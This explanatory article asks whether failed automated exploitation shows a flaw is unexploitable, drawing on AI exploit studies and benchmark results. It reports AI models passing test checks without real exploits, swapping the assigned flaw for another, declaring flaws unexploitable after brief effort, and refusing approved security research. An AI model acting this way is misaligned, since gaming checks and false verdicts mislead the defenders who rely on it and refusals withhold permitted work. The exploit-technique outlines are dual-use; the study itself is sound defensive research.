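# Failed automated exploitation as evidence that a vulnerability is not exploitable

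## Vulnerabilities, exploits and automated attempts to exploit them

Automated exploitation is the use of a program to try to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Criminals do it, and so do defenders, who run such tools against their own systems to learn which known flaws an attacker could use. If the tool produces a working attack, the flaw is exploitable. Often it produces nothing, and the defenders then have to decide whether the flaw is harmless or whether its repair can merely wait, and for how long.

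A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner never meant to allow, such as reading another user's data. A finding is a report to a security team, from a scanning tool, an outside researcher or an AI system, that a piece of software has or may have a vulnerability. Someone must then decide when to fix it. Publicly known vulnerabilities carry a CVE number, an identifier from a shared catalogue. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have. Attackers and researchers usually start with a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw and often does no more than crash the program. The difficulty of turning a proof of concept into an exploit varies a great deal, as two flaws from early 2026 illustrate.

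### From flaw to attack

The first is CVE-2026-2796, a memory-safety flaw in the Firefox browser. Firefox runs JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled code. When WebAssembly modules pass values to one another, the browser's engine normally checks that both sides agree on each value's type, such as a number or a reference to an object in memory. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaw to a shortcut that skipped this check to speed up one unusual kind of function call. One module could then pass a plain number, and another would use the same bits as a memory address.

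The proof of concept passed the number 4, and the program crashed when the engine tried to read memory at address 4. An attacker could choose the number, and therefore the address. Ben Asher and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had asked the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write an exploit, and the model used the engine's confusion between numbers and objects in both directions. One direction revealed where an object was in memory. The other made the engine treat an address chosen by the attacker as the location of an object. Exploit writers call partial capabilities like these primitives. The model used the two primitives to read and write at any address in the process, and then to run code of its own. The finished exploit read a secret file and wrote a copy of it elsewhere, which a script in that engine should not be able to do.

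The second flaw, in the website publishing software Ghost, was in how it built database queries, not in how it handled memory. One function inserted text from the visitor's request directly into the part of a query that sets the sort order. The database could not distinguish this text from the site's own instructions, so it ran any instructions the request contained. According to Anthropic's disclosure record, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, an attacker needed only a key that Ghost prints in the source of its public pages. The replies did not contain the stolen data, but they differed depending on whether a condition in the request was true of the database. About 2,600 requests were enough to recover the administrator's email address, a scrambled form of the password and a secret key that gives full control of the site. OSV's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026), an entry in a public database of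 open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Anthropic reported it on 15 February 2026 and Ghost's developers released a patch the next day. The patched code passes the visitor's text to the database as a value, separately from the query.

Nothing crashed along the way. To recognise that break-in, one has to know which data a visitor ought not to see.

### Mitigations

A mitigation is a defence that leaves the flaw in the code but makes it harder, or impossible, to exploit. Address randomisation loads a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know which addresses to target. A stack canary is a secret value stored beside a function's return address. The program checks this value and stops if an overflow has overwritten it. A sandbox restricts what a process can access, so an attacker who has taken over the process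 still cannot reach the rest of the machine.

Because of these defences, one primitive is rarely enough. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, often allows only one forbidden action, a read or a write. When addresses are random, an attacker who can write to memory doesn't know where to write, and so also needs a flaw that leaks an address. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, chained two, three and sometimes four flaws in this way. The Firefox exploit was easier because the test build lacked the browser's sandbox. Anthropic acknowledged that Firefox's layered defences would have been effective against the exploit.

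### The tools

Vulnerability scanners check systems against a library of known flaws. OWASP ZAP, a free scanner for web applications, sends inputs modelled on known attacks to a running system and reports any reply that matches a known pattern. Some scanner checks involve no attack. For example, Tenable's *FreeBSD -- Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* flags a machine if its version of the FreeBSD operating system is older than the repaired one. Scans take few resources and can be repeated, but they can miss unfamiliar flaws. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ZAP identified none of the 40 critical web flaws in CVE-Bench, a public test set, when researchers ran it once against each.

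Exploit generators based on program analysis work out which inputs lead the program down which path, express the requirements of an attack as constraints on the input, and pass those constraints to a mathematical solver. Researchers have built such tools since at least 2011. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym* how much these tools often assume, for instance that the flaw is a stack or heap overflow, or that memory has a predetermined layout and certain defences are off. When its assumptions don't hold, a generator may return nothing even if the flaw is exploitable.

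AI agents, the newest kind of tool, combine a large language model, which generates text and code, with other software in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes a cycle in which the model observes the current state, picks an action, executes it and reasons over the result before choosing the next. The agent keeps a memory of what has failed and revises its plan as results come in. The review also found that researchers use "agent" inconsistently, for anything from one model with a tool to a whole team of them. Agents mostly operate the older tools rather than replace them. For example, AXE, Sajadi and colleagues' agent system, runs sqlmap, a program that automates attacks of the kind that worked on Ghost.

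### One attempt from start to finish

AXE tests reports of flaws in web applications. One of its runs concerned WP Frontend Profile, an add-on that lets visitors to a WordPress site register accounts.

Sajadi and colleagues gave the agent the suspected type of weakness (improper privilege management), the file and lines under suspicion, the application's source code, and a running copy of the application in an isolated container. They withheld the public advisory, the patch and any existing exploit, and blocked internet access. The agent could use a command line, utilities for searching the source, and a program that lists which pages of the application answer requests. One instance of the language model GPT-4o planned, another read source code, and another sent the requests. The agent had five rounds of planning and attempting. An automatic check outside the agent, called the oracle, decided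 whether an attempt succeeded. For this flaw, it tested whether the newly created account had administrator rights.

The planner first tried to register an account with the administrator role, but the site rejected the request. The planner then had the source code searched for the reason, and learned that the code that assigns a role runs only if the registration request includes a one-time token, a hidden marker and a full set of fields. A revised attempt supplied all of these, the site created an administrator, and the oracle confirmed it. AXE then wrote a report with the steps to reproduce the attack and a suggested repair.

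With a budget of one round, the same run would have ended in a negative result (no working exploit), even though any visitor to the site could exploit the flaw.

Other experiments use different inputs, time limits and oracles. Wang and colleagues give agents the crashing input and the source code, and allow two hours for each of 898 flaws. Their oracle checks whether the agent has obtained a secret value that it can reach only through unauthorised code execution. A second AI agent then reviews the record of each success, because agents often exploited a different flaw from the one under test. Ben Asher and colleagues ran their Firefox test about 350 times, with a variety of hints, and had to tighten the check repeatedly because Claude kept finding ways to pass it without a real exploit. An oracle can therefore record false successes as well as false failures, so a result of "exploited" also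 needs inspection.

### Why defenders test by exploiting

Security teams have more findings than they can check. Sajadi and colleagues cite studies in which teams review over 100 newly disclosed vulnerabilities a day and have backlogs of more than 100,000. AI is adding to these findings. By April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had thousands of findings from Mythos Preview that they rated high or critical, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Teams also have little time to respond to attacks. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), guidance published in July by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, estimates that exploitation begins on average seven days before a patch is released.

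Trying the attack can also correct a judgement made by reading the code. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server, which FreeBSD (2026) announced on 26 March. The server copied up to 400 bytes from a network packet into a space with room for 96. The researchers say that, from the source code, they might have dismissed the overflow as unexploitable, assuming a stack canary would catch it. But the compiler setting that FreeBSD used adds canaries only to functions that hold arrays of characters, and this one held integers. FreeBSD did not randomise its kernel's address either. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit, which revealed that these defences were missing.

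At least one trial of exploitation as a filter has been encouraging. Sajadi and colleagues ran the code scanner Semgrep on Letta, an open-source platform for AI agents, and got 122 findings, of which 9 concerned code that the program executes on the fly. AXE spent an average of about eight minutes on each of the nine and exploited four. Three of the exploits confirmed a known vulnerability, and the fourth exposed a flaw with no public record. The researchers inspected the five failures by hand and found no way for an outsider to reach the code in the tested configuration, so the failures did coincide with harmless findings. However, nine findings from one project are a small sample, and AXE failed on most of the flaws in CVE-Bench, all of which are real vulnerabilities.

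Czarniak turns the idea into a rule for routing findings that an AI agent has raised in a company's own code. The agent must write a test that attempts the exploit, and the test runs in a sandbox with limits on time and number of tries. If the exploit works, an engineer reviews the ticket. If the test fails, the system discards the ticket, even if the failure came from a syntax error in the test. The rule has some merit for its intended use, since many such findings describe flaws that do not exist and nobody has time to read them all. Czarniak warns about false negatives, chiefly flaws that the model never notices. But the rule also produces false negatives by design, because it discards tickets for real flaws when the test contains a syntax error.

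### What is at stake in a failure

A successful exploit shows that the flaw is exploitable in the tested setting. People may still disagree about whether it would work in other settings and which attackers could use it. Carlini and colleagues hold that anyone on the internet could use the FreeBSD flaw without logging in, while FreeBSD says in its impact statement that an attacker must be authenticated to run code in the kernel. Czarniak adds that agents often produce working attacks that only an administrator could launch, or that target code no user can reach.

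A failed attempt to exploit a vulnerability settles less than a successful one. The flaw may be impossible to exploit, but a mitigation may also have stopped this particular attack, or the agent may have sent a malformed request or run out of rounds. Memory errors at least produce a crash that a machine can detect. For flaws in a program's permissions or business rules, Czarniak writes, an agent whose attack has no clear effect cannot reliably tell whether the vulnerability was imaginary or the attack was badly made. Sajadi and colleagues conclude that a failed run "does not disprove the report", which should stay in the queue for a person to review.

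A team reading these results must decide which findings to repair first and which to close as harmless. A failed exploit attempt might justify giving a finding lower priority, since a person or a better tool can still return to it. But if the team closes the finding and the flaw is exploitable after all, the next person to examine it may be an attacker.

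## What "not exploitable" can mean

When a security team closes a finding as "not exploitable", it may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| No input can ever turn the flaw into an attack | A proof that covers every state the flaw makes reachable | An error in the proof, or an attacker with powers the proof left out |
| Nobody can exploit it in this build and configuration | A check of the code, settings and defences in the product as installed | A changed setting, a new release, a second flaw |
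| A given attacker cannot exploit it at a given cost by a given date | Serious attempts with comparable skill and budget | More money, better tools, the passing of time |
| Nobody is expected to exploit it | Records of real attacks, and forecasts based on them | A change in what attackers want |

If no input can exploit a flaw, the flaw is safe in every build and against every attacker. Whether anyone will try to exploit a flaw is a separate question that depends on attackers' choices. A flaw in an obscure product may be easy to exploit and still attract no attackers.

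### No input can ever turn the flaw into an attack

Proving that a vulnerability is not exploitable first requires a definition of an exploit. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), the security researcher Thomas Dullien offers one aimed mainly at flaws that corrupt a program's memory.

He starts with the machine the developer meant to build. It has a fixed set of states, and each input moves it from one state to another. His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, all nonzero 32-bit numbers. If a user sends a new password with a secret, the server stores them. If the user sends a stored password, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the pair.

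The developer also wants the server to have what Dullien calls a security property, a condition that always holds. Here, someone who doesn't know a password should have no better way to get the secret than guessing. With 2^32 possible passwords, the chance of having obtained the secret after *n* inputs should be at most *n*/2^32.

The developer has only an ordinary computer, so they write a program that imitates the intended server on it. The computer's memory can hold far more combinations of values than the server has states. Dullien calls a combination sane if it corresponds to a state of the intended server, and transitory if it occurs partway through an operation and always leads to a sane state. Every other combination is a weird state. A programming mistake or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state.

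The program usually cannot detect this and goes on applying its normal operations to data that no longer make sense, which usually produces another weird state. An attacker who keeps sending inputs can therefore steer the computer through states the developer never planned for. The inputs work like instructions in a programming language, and Dullien calls the accidental computer that runs them a weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property.

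Under this definition, a flaw is unexploitable if no sequence of inputs leads from the weird states it makes reachable to such a violation. Dullien determines whether this holds for two versions of the server against the same attacker. The attacker may pause the program at any moment and flip one bit of memory, once, anywhere except in a few protected cells.

The faster version of the server keeps its pairs in linked lists, where each entry holds the memory location of the next. Flipping one bit of a location makes the server start reading an entry one cell too late, so it treats a secret the attacker stored earlier as a password. When the server deletes this bogus entry, it overwrites another user's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the other user's secret.

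The slower version keeps its pairs in a plain array and searches it from end to end. Dullien lists five kinds of change that one flipped bit can make to this array. Three produce another sane state, and two produce a weird state, either because two entries now have the same password or because a stored secret has become zero. He then argues that an attacker who cannot flip bits could get the same secrets out of the server by sending at most 10,000 more inputs, mostly to fill and empty places in the array. The flipped bit therefore helps an attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses out of 4.3 billion would.

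Such a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should guarantee, a definition of what the attacker can do, and an account of every weird state the attacker can reach. Each of these can be wrong or too narrow. Dullien's result covers one flipped bit and would not carry over to an attacker who can flip two. He does not prove that his list of changes is complete, and leaves readers to verify it by inspecting the 45-line program. An earlier version of the argument, in the slides *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016), omits the case in which a flipped bit makes two passwords identical.

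Large programs make the task much harder. The weird machine's instructions come from the program's own operations, so a more complex program tends to give the attacker more to work with. Both the attacker and anyone trying to show that these instructions are harmless have to discover by experiment what they do. Many flaws also let an attacker enter the weird machine from many starting states, and a proof has to cover all of them. The blogger Patrick Durusau, in notes on a talk by Dullien, calls the proof "mostly rote exhaustion" of the possible transitions and says that the example is several orders of magnitude simpler than most software.

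Expert judgement is a poor substitute. Dullien lists cases that many specialists wrongly believed were useless to attackers: flaws in the mail server Sendmail and the web server Apache, and random bit flips caused by faulty memory chips. He concludes that, given enough time to prepare an attack, "non-exploitability is the exception, not the rule". This seems a reasonable default for memory corruption, because a single flipped bit is enough to exploit the linked-list server, and most real programs are full of data that refer to other data.

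In his slides, Dullien calls a program correct if software alone cannot bring about a weird state. A program with a confirmed memory-corruption flaw is not correct in this sense, so to show that the flaw is not exploitable, a team has to prove that every weird state the attacker can reach leads back to a harmless one.

### Not exploitable in this build and configuration

For most products, customers need to know whether the flaw matters in the version they have installed. Software suppliers can tell them in a VEX document, a machine-readable statement of whether a known vulnerability affects a product. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists five reasons a supplier may give for the status "not affected".

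A product can be unexploitable because it doesn't contain the vulnerable component, or because it contains the component without the vulnerable code, for instance when the compiler has removed an unused function. In other products, the code is present but never runs. CISA's example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Programs that used the library only to generate random numbers were not vulnerable, because the random-number function never calls the faulty code.

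The code may also run without the attacker being able to influence it. CISA's example is a product that has the Windows flaw EternalBlue, but the network ports an attack needs are closed and the user cannot open them. Finally, an attacker may be able to influence the code but be blocked by a built-in protection, such as a check that cleans the input before it reaches the code.

A supplier can establish all of this by examining the product, without attacking it. This evidence is more direct than a failed exploit, because if a component isn't in the product, the attacker's skill makes no difference.

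CISA warns suppliers against assuming a single path of execution, since an attacker may be able to divert the program onto another. It leaves chained attacks involving future or unknown risks out of scope, and describes built-in protections as complete only against "known attack vectors". A supplier's claim that a protection prevents exploitation therefore depends on when it is made, because someone may later find a way around the protection. CISA describes these statuses as assertions that customers may accept or reject, and has since moved the document to its archive of material that may be out of date.

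Experiments can help identify which settings affect whether an exploit works. In *Autosploit*, Moscovich, Bitton and colleagues (2020) automatically ran known exploits against a vulnerable Linux machine while varying its configuration, such as its open ports, running services and installed packages. Testing each setting separately would take too long, so their method changes many at once and narrows down the group that affects the result. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which produces scores out of 10, lets analysts adjust a score to their own environment, but Moscovich and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which characteristics to look for or how to measure them.

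However, their definition ties a necessary condition to a particular exploit. One of their examples is a flaw in Samba, a file-sharing program, that lets a remote attacker run commands. The exploit uses the programming languages Ruby or Perl on the victim's machine to open a connection back to the attacker. If neither is installed, this exploit fails, but the attacker can still send commands to the flawed program and may find another way to use them. A team that replays a known exploit and sees it fail has learned that its configuration stops that exploit. It would need to know why the exploit failed before extending the result to other exploits.

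### Not exploitable by a given attacker, at a given cost, by a given date

Security certification has long used limited claims of this type. Common Criteria (2017), an international standard for evaluating security products, defines "attack potential" as a measure of the effort needed for an attack, expressed in terms of the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation. The standard also distinguishes proving something, which requires formal mathematical analysis, from demonstrating it, which requires less rigour.

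Evaluators test up to a chosen level of attack potential. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), they are not expected to determine whether flaws that require a stronger attacker are exploitable. The note covers such flaws under "residual vulnerabilities". It also calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed between the earlier search and the final evaluation report.

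A certificate issued in this way therefore depends on an attacker of stated strength and on a recent date. A failed automated attempt would be much more useful if it were reported with the same information. A later reader can compare "GPT-4o, five rounds, with source code, no exploit" with the attackers they worry about, but can't tell from "not exploitable" whether the tool had five rounds or five hundred.

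Failed attempts are the natural evidence that a flaw is hard to exploit in practice. If several skilled people or capable tools have failed to exploit it on a realistic budget, an attacker of similar ability would probably have trouble too. The evidence becomes weaker as the attacker gets stronger or the attempts get older.

### Nobody is expected to exploit it

Here the evidence comes from what attackers do. CISA maintains a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. MITRE (2022), which maintains a widely used list of software weaknesses, gave the catalogue's records particular attention when ranking the most dangerous weaknesses. Forecasts such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimate how likely attacks are in the near future.

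A confirmed attack shows that attackers are interested in a vulnerability, but one missing from the catalogue may have gone unattacked or may have been used against victims who haven't noticed. A newly found flaw, such as one that a company's AI agent found this morning in the company's own code, has had no time to build up a record. For such a flaw, the team has to judge how attractive the target is, and the result of an exploitation attempt makes up more of its evidence.

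### From a failed attempt to a conclusion

A team that closes a finding because its tool failed to exploit it is reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The tool tried to exploit the flaw and failed.
2. If the flaw were exploitable, the tool would probably have succeeded.
3. So the flaw is probably not exploitable.

The record of the run can show whether premise 1 is true, if someone checks that the tool really made an attempt. A test that stopped on a syntax error doesn't count as an attempt.

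The strength of the argument depends mainly on premise 2. Suppose a team runs two tools on the same flaw and both fail. The team has already tried both on 100 similar flaws that people are known to have exploited, and one tool succeeded on 95 while the other succeeded on 5. Premise 1 is true of both tools, but premise 2 is plausible only for the one that succeeded on 95. The other tool fails on nearly every flaw, exploitable or not, so its failure is almost no evidence that this flaw is not exploitable. A tool's sensitivity is the share of exploitable flaws that it exploits with a given budget. Premise 2 assumes that this share is high for flaws like the one at hand.

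Premise 2 would be false of AXE on flaws like those in CVE-Bench, most of which it failed to exploit. On Letta, the findings AXE failed to exploit were harmless, but the researchers knew this only because they had checked the configuration themselves. That check would have supported the same conclusion even if AXE had never run.

The conclusion can be false even if premise 2 is true. If almost every finding of a certain type turns out to be exploitable, a failed attempt may well be one of the tool's rare misses. So the team also needs some idea of how likely the flaw was to be exploitable, based on what it knew before the attempt.

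"Exploitable" has to mean the same thing in premise 2 and in the conclusion. If it means that some input, however hard to find, could turn the flaw into an attack, premise 2 requires a tool that would probably find any attack that exists. Nobody has grounds to believe this of a tool working on a large program. If it means exploitable in this configuration by anyone at all, the tool has to be at least as good as the best attacker. If it means exploitable by an attacker with about the same skill, information and budget as the tool, premise 2 becomes believable, and a team can test it on flaws with known exploits, but the conclusion then applies only to attackers like that.

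So a failed attempt is direct evidence only for the claim about a given attacker, cost and date. It can help support the other claims when combined with more evidence. For example, if the log shows that a protection stopped the attack, and someone then confirms that the protection has no gaps, the team has support for a claim about the configuration. A flaw that is difficult to exploit may also deter some attackers, which makes attacks less likely, though attackers have other reasons for choosing their targets.

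The tool also has to check for the attack that matters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ExploitGym oracle, which accepts only unauthorised code execution, leaves out other serious outcomes, such as the ability to read or write memory at will. In Dullien's linked-list server, the attacker steals a secret without running any code or diverting the program from its normal instructions. A tool that checked only for code execution would record a failure there.

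Some practitioners would put the burden of proof entirely on whoever claims a weakness is safe. In a 2022 mailing-list discussion of how to define weaknesses and vulnerabilities (*CWE/CAPEC Definitions*), RT Hatfield, an analyst at Home Depot, proposed treating every identified weakness as a vulnerability until someone proves otherwise. The proof could be a specific control designed and proven to block exploitation, or a logical demonstration that an attacker can't reach the weakness. The first matches the configuration check, and the second is a small-scale version of the reasoning Dullien uses. Hatfield does not mention failed attacks.

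That rule is sound for closing a finding permanently, but it is too demanding for deciding what to repair this week, since few teams could write a demonstration for every finding in their backlog. For that decision, a failed exploitation attempt by a tool of known sensitivity is reason enough to give a finding lower priority.

### A crash that appeared only in a debug build

One of the attempts in ExploitGym tests all four claims. It involves a flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The flaw is in one of the compilers V8 uses to turn JavaScript into fast machine code. ClusterFuzz, Google's automated bug-finding system, reported it in October 2025. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a short description and a five-line proof of concept.

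The proof of concept crashed only a debug build, a version for developers with extra internal checks. One of those checks failed and stopped the program. On the release build, the version meant for ordinary use, the same five lines produced a harmless, common JavaScript error. A team that closed the finding after seeing that error would have seemed justified.

GPT-5.4 first confirmed that the supplied input did not corrupt memory in the release build. It then worked out that the flaw depended on the kind of object the code received, not on the particular value in the proof of concept. When it supplied a different kind of object, the compiled code treated that non-text object as text and read memory past its end. From there GPT-5.4 gained the ability to read memory at any address and eventually ran its own code. The oracle and the reviewing agent both accepted the exploit.

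The experiment refutes the claim that no input can ever turn the flaw into an attack. The harmless error came from one input, so it could not support a claim about all inputs. Judgements based on a proof of concept often have this weakness, because its author usually wanted to trigger the flaw and had no reason to look for its most damaging form.

Wang and colleagues had switched off several protections that a real browser uses, including address randomisation and V8's heap sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach from corrupted objects. The release build was exploitable without these protections, but GPT-5.4 no longer achieved code execution once the researchers switched them back on. They explain that randomisation kept the model from reliably working out the addresses it needed, while the sandboxes blocked later steps.

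That explanation concerns the route GPT-5.4 took. To conclude that nobody can exploit the flaw with the protections on, we would have to show that every other route is closed too, which the experiment doesn't attempt. Among other V8 flaws, GPT-5.4 exploited 15 with protections off and none of those with protections on. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 38 with protections off and 17 of those with protections on. We can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could exploit this particular flaw in the protected build, but they do show that GPT-5.4's failures are a poor guide to what a stronger attacker can do.

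The experiment provides no evidence about whether to expect attacks. Every flaw in ExploitGym already had a patch, so the likelihood of an attack would depend on how many systems still run the unpatched version and what attackers could gain from them.

The failed run does show that GPT-5.4, in the spring of 2026, did not turn the flaw into code execution in this test with protections on. Wang and colleagues say their results come from a single attempt per task, limited in time and cost, and that more attempts or resources might raise the success rates. Even the same model might therefore succeed on another try.

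## Why attempts fail on flaws that are exploitable

An exploitation tool often fails on a flaw that the model inside it could have exploited with better instructions, more time or more information. Researchers who test AI systems use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools, budget or access. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the best possible conditions, but researchers can test one model on the same flaws under two sets of conditions. If the model exploits a flaw only under the second set, that flaw was exploitable and the earlier failure was a false negative.

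A wide gap undermines the assumption that the tool would probably have succeeded if the flaw were exploitable. It also means that the tool's sensitivity depends on the model, the budget, the level of access the provider allows, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions.

### Misunderstanding the flaw

When Sajadi and colleagues ran AXE with GPT-4o on the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench, it exploited 10 (25%) in a single run and 12 (30%) at least once in five runs. It failed on the other 28 every time.

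The researchers also tested two reduced versions of AXE with the same model. One had no source code and no report of the weakness's type and location, so it had to attack each application from the outside. It exploited 4 flaws in five runs, the same number as T-Agent and AutoGPT, two earlier agent systems that also work from the outside. The other had all the information but used a single agent for every job, and it exploited 7. The full version exploited every flaw that either reduced version did. At least 8 of the outside version's failures therefore came from how the researchers set it up, since GPT-4o exploited those flaws once it could read the code and divide the work.

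Two of the researchers then read the records of the failed runs. They set aside three flaws that did not suit the method, for instance because the source code was unavailable, and classified what went wrong in the other 25. A run could fail for several reasons.

| Cause of failure | Runs, of 25 | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the vulnerability | 15 | Wrong assumption about logins and permissions (6) |
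| Attacked the wrong part of the application | 11 | Wrong entry point (10) |
| Skipped a necessary preparation | 11 | Ignored a login or role requirement (5) |
| Built a faulty request | 6 | Wrong values in the request (4) |
| Wasted its attempts | 5 | Repeated an action that had already failed (4) |

In four runs, the agent misunderstood the flaw because of how the report it had received labelled the type of weakness. For example, it took a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, to be only a way of reading files, and did not consider creating or deleting them. In three other runs, the agent assumed that the application had a defence it lacked, such as a sandbox. In two, it declared the flaw not exploitable before exploring properly.

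Failed runs in which the agent imagined a defence or reached an early verdict would mislead a defender the most. After a failure, AXE summarises what it tried and saw. If it attributes the failure to a sandbox, the summary looks like evidence about the configuration, so someone has to check that the sandbox exists.

The agent sometimes took the lack of a response as a sign of a defence. On CVE-2024-31611, it sent malformed requests, received no visible response, concluded that a defence was blocking them, and sent the same faulty requests again. On CVE-2024-2359, the agent faced a real restriction, which it could have lifted by changing a setting through one part of the application before attacking through another. The responses indicated that the current settings blocked code execution, but the planner kept ordering the same direct attack.

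More attempts of the same kind would probably have helped in few of these runs, because only one of the 25 ran out of budget. In 19, the planner made the first serious mistake. Conventional tools compensated for some mistakes in carrying out a plan, as when sqlmap built working requests where the model's were wrong and a directory scanner found pages the model had missed. Neither tool could correct a plan based on a misunderstanding of the flaw.

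Sajadi and colleagues caution that AXE had accurate information about where to look, because they located each flaw by hand using patches, advisories and public exploits. They have not measured how much the results depend on that accuracy. A team that gives AXE raw scanner output might see a lower success rate.

### Trying again with the same scaffold

GPT-4o is an old model, so its 30% is a poor guide to current tools. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer open models on CVE-Bench 2.1 in two settings. The agent received a description of the vulnerability in the one-day setting but not in the zero-day setting. Unlike AXE, it had no source code, so the scores are not directly comparable with AXE's.

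For each model, the researchers first ran a simple agent 16 times on each flaw and counted a success if any run worked. They then gave the same model up to 16 runs in which the scaffold could change after a failure. After a failed run, a model reads the log, separates confirmed facts from guesses, and lists competing explanations for what blocked the attack. It then edits parts of the scaffold, such as the strategy instructions, the rules for using the command line, or the library of attack techniques. Several revised agents compete, and the next round starts from the most promising ones.

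| Model | Zero-day, fixed scaffold | Zero-day, revised scaffold | One-day, fixed scaffold | One-day, revised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 20.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.5% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

Revising the scaffold around Qwen3-235B more than doubled its zero-day score without any change to the model. Across this test and two others, running the original agent 16 times instead of 4 added an average of 1.4 percentage points, while revising the scaffold added 13.6 points on top of the 16-run score. An agent with fixed instructions tends to fail for the same reason each time, so repeated identical failures may reflect a single mistake.

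One of their examples is a hacking competition challenge that 4.1% of 1,096 teams solved. Like the attack on Ghost, it required learning secret data from small differences between replies. The first agent did not notice that the replies carried this information in encoded cookies, and it used up its budget trying to forge credentials. After three rounds of revision, an agent recovered the administrator's password in 18 steps.

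The comparison is limited because the revised agents use extra computation to diagnose their failures, while the 16-run baseline does not. Fan and colleagues also left out the strongest closed models, so the best score here, 45%, is not the highest achievable on CVE-Bench in 2026.

Models and people also don't always fail on the same flaws. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that nearly all models failed on two old, public web vulnerabilities, with or without detailed guidance. One lets an attacker run commands (CVE-2022-22963) and the other is a path traversal (CVE-2021-41773). *PACEbench* (2025), the test set that contains both, reports that people using an online practice platform succeeded on them 49% and 30% of the time. Models did relatively well on a third flaw, which lets an attacker read files, though only 32% of the people succeeded on it. People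 who choose to use a practice platform may be better than average, but these results are a reason not to treat a model's failure as a sign that human attackers will struggle.

### Giving up, refusing and running into filters

ExploitGym is a harder test, mostly of low-level errors such as corrupted memory. Wang and colleagues drew its 898 flaws from 161 ordinary open-source projects (520 flaws), V8 (185) and the Linux kernel (193). In the main experiment, the agents had a two-hour limit and did not see the patches, and the usual mitigations were off. The researchers ran the models under OpenAI and Anthropic programs that, for approved security research, disable the safety filters that block requests such as exploit writing.

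| Model | Exploited, of 898 | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Average minutes per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 102.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 103.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 118.0 |

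Unlike CVE-Bench, this set may contain flaws that nobody can exploit, and the researchers don't have a working exploit for each one. A failure is therefore not always a false negative, but it is one if another run exploited the same flaw. Across all their experiments, including some longer ones, the models exploited 239 different flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 of these, so it missed at least 232 exploitable flaws.

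Opus 4.7 exploited about half as many flaws as the older Opus 4.6. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each flaw, out of the 120 it was allowed. Wang and colleagues read the records and found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently stopped early after judging the flaw non-exploitable. They do not count these verdicts or check each one, so some may have been right. But there is little reason to trust the verdicts of a model that misses so many exploitable flaws, and a team that records "not exploitable" after such a run is relying on a judgment the model made in minutes.

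Some agents gave up on the assigned flaw and exploited a different one. Mythos Preview obtained the secret value that proves code execution on 226 targets, but it used a different flaw on 69 of them. GPT-5.5 obtained it on 210 targets and used a different flaw on 90. Usually the agent had found a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. More rarely, it had concluded that the assigned flaw was not exploitable and looked for another. Wang and colleagues rightly record these cases as failures because they are assessing the assigned flaw. For a defender, such a failure means that the agent did not finish its attempt on the assigned flaw and found another flaw.

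The models also refused some tasks, citing safety. GPT-5.4 declined to develop an exploit for 36 flaws and GLM-5.1 for 23, even though the researchers had switched off the providers' filters where they could. The models' reluctance came from training, and a program for approved researchers doesn't remove it. If results are recorded only as "exploited" or "not exploited", a refusal is counted the same way as a failure on the hardest flaws.

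Filters had a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5 and ran it with their ordinary prompt. The filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests to the model and never got past initial exploration. The same model had exploited 120 flaws with the filters off. The blocked attempts therefore give a team no information about whether its software is safe, because the result would be the same either way.

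### Public models as a defender's tool in late 2026

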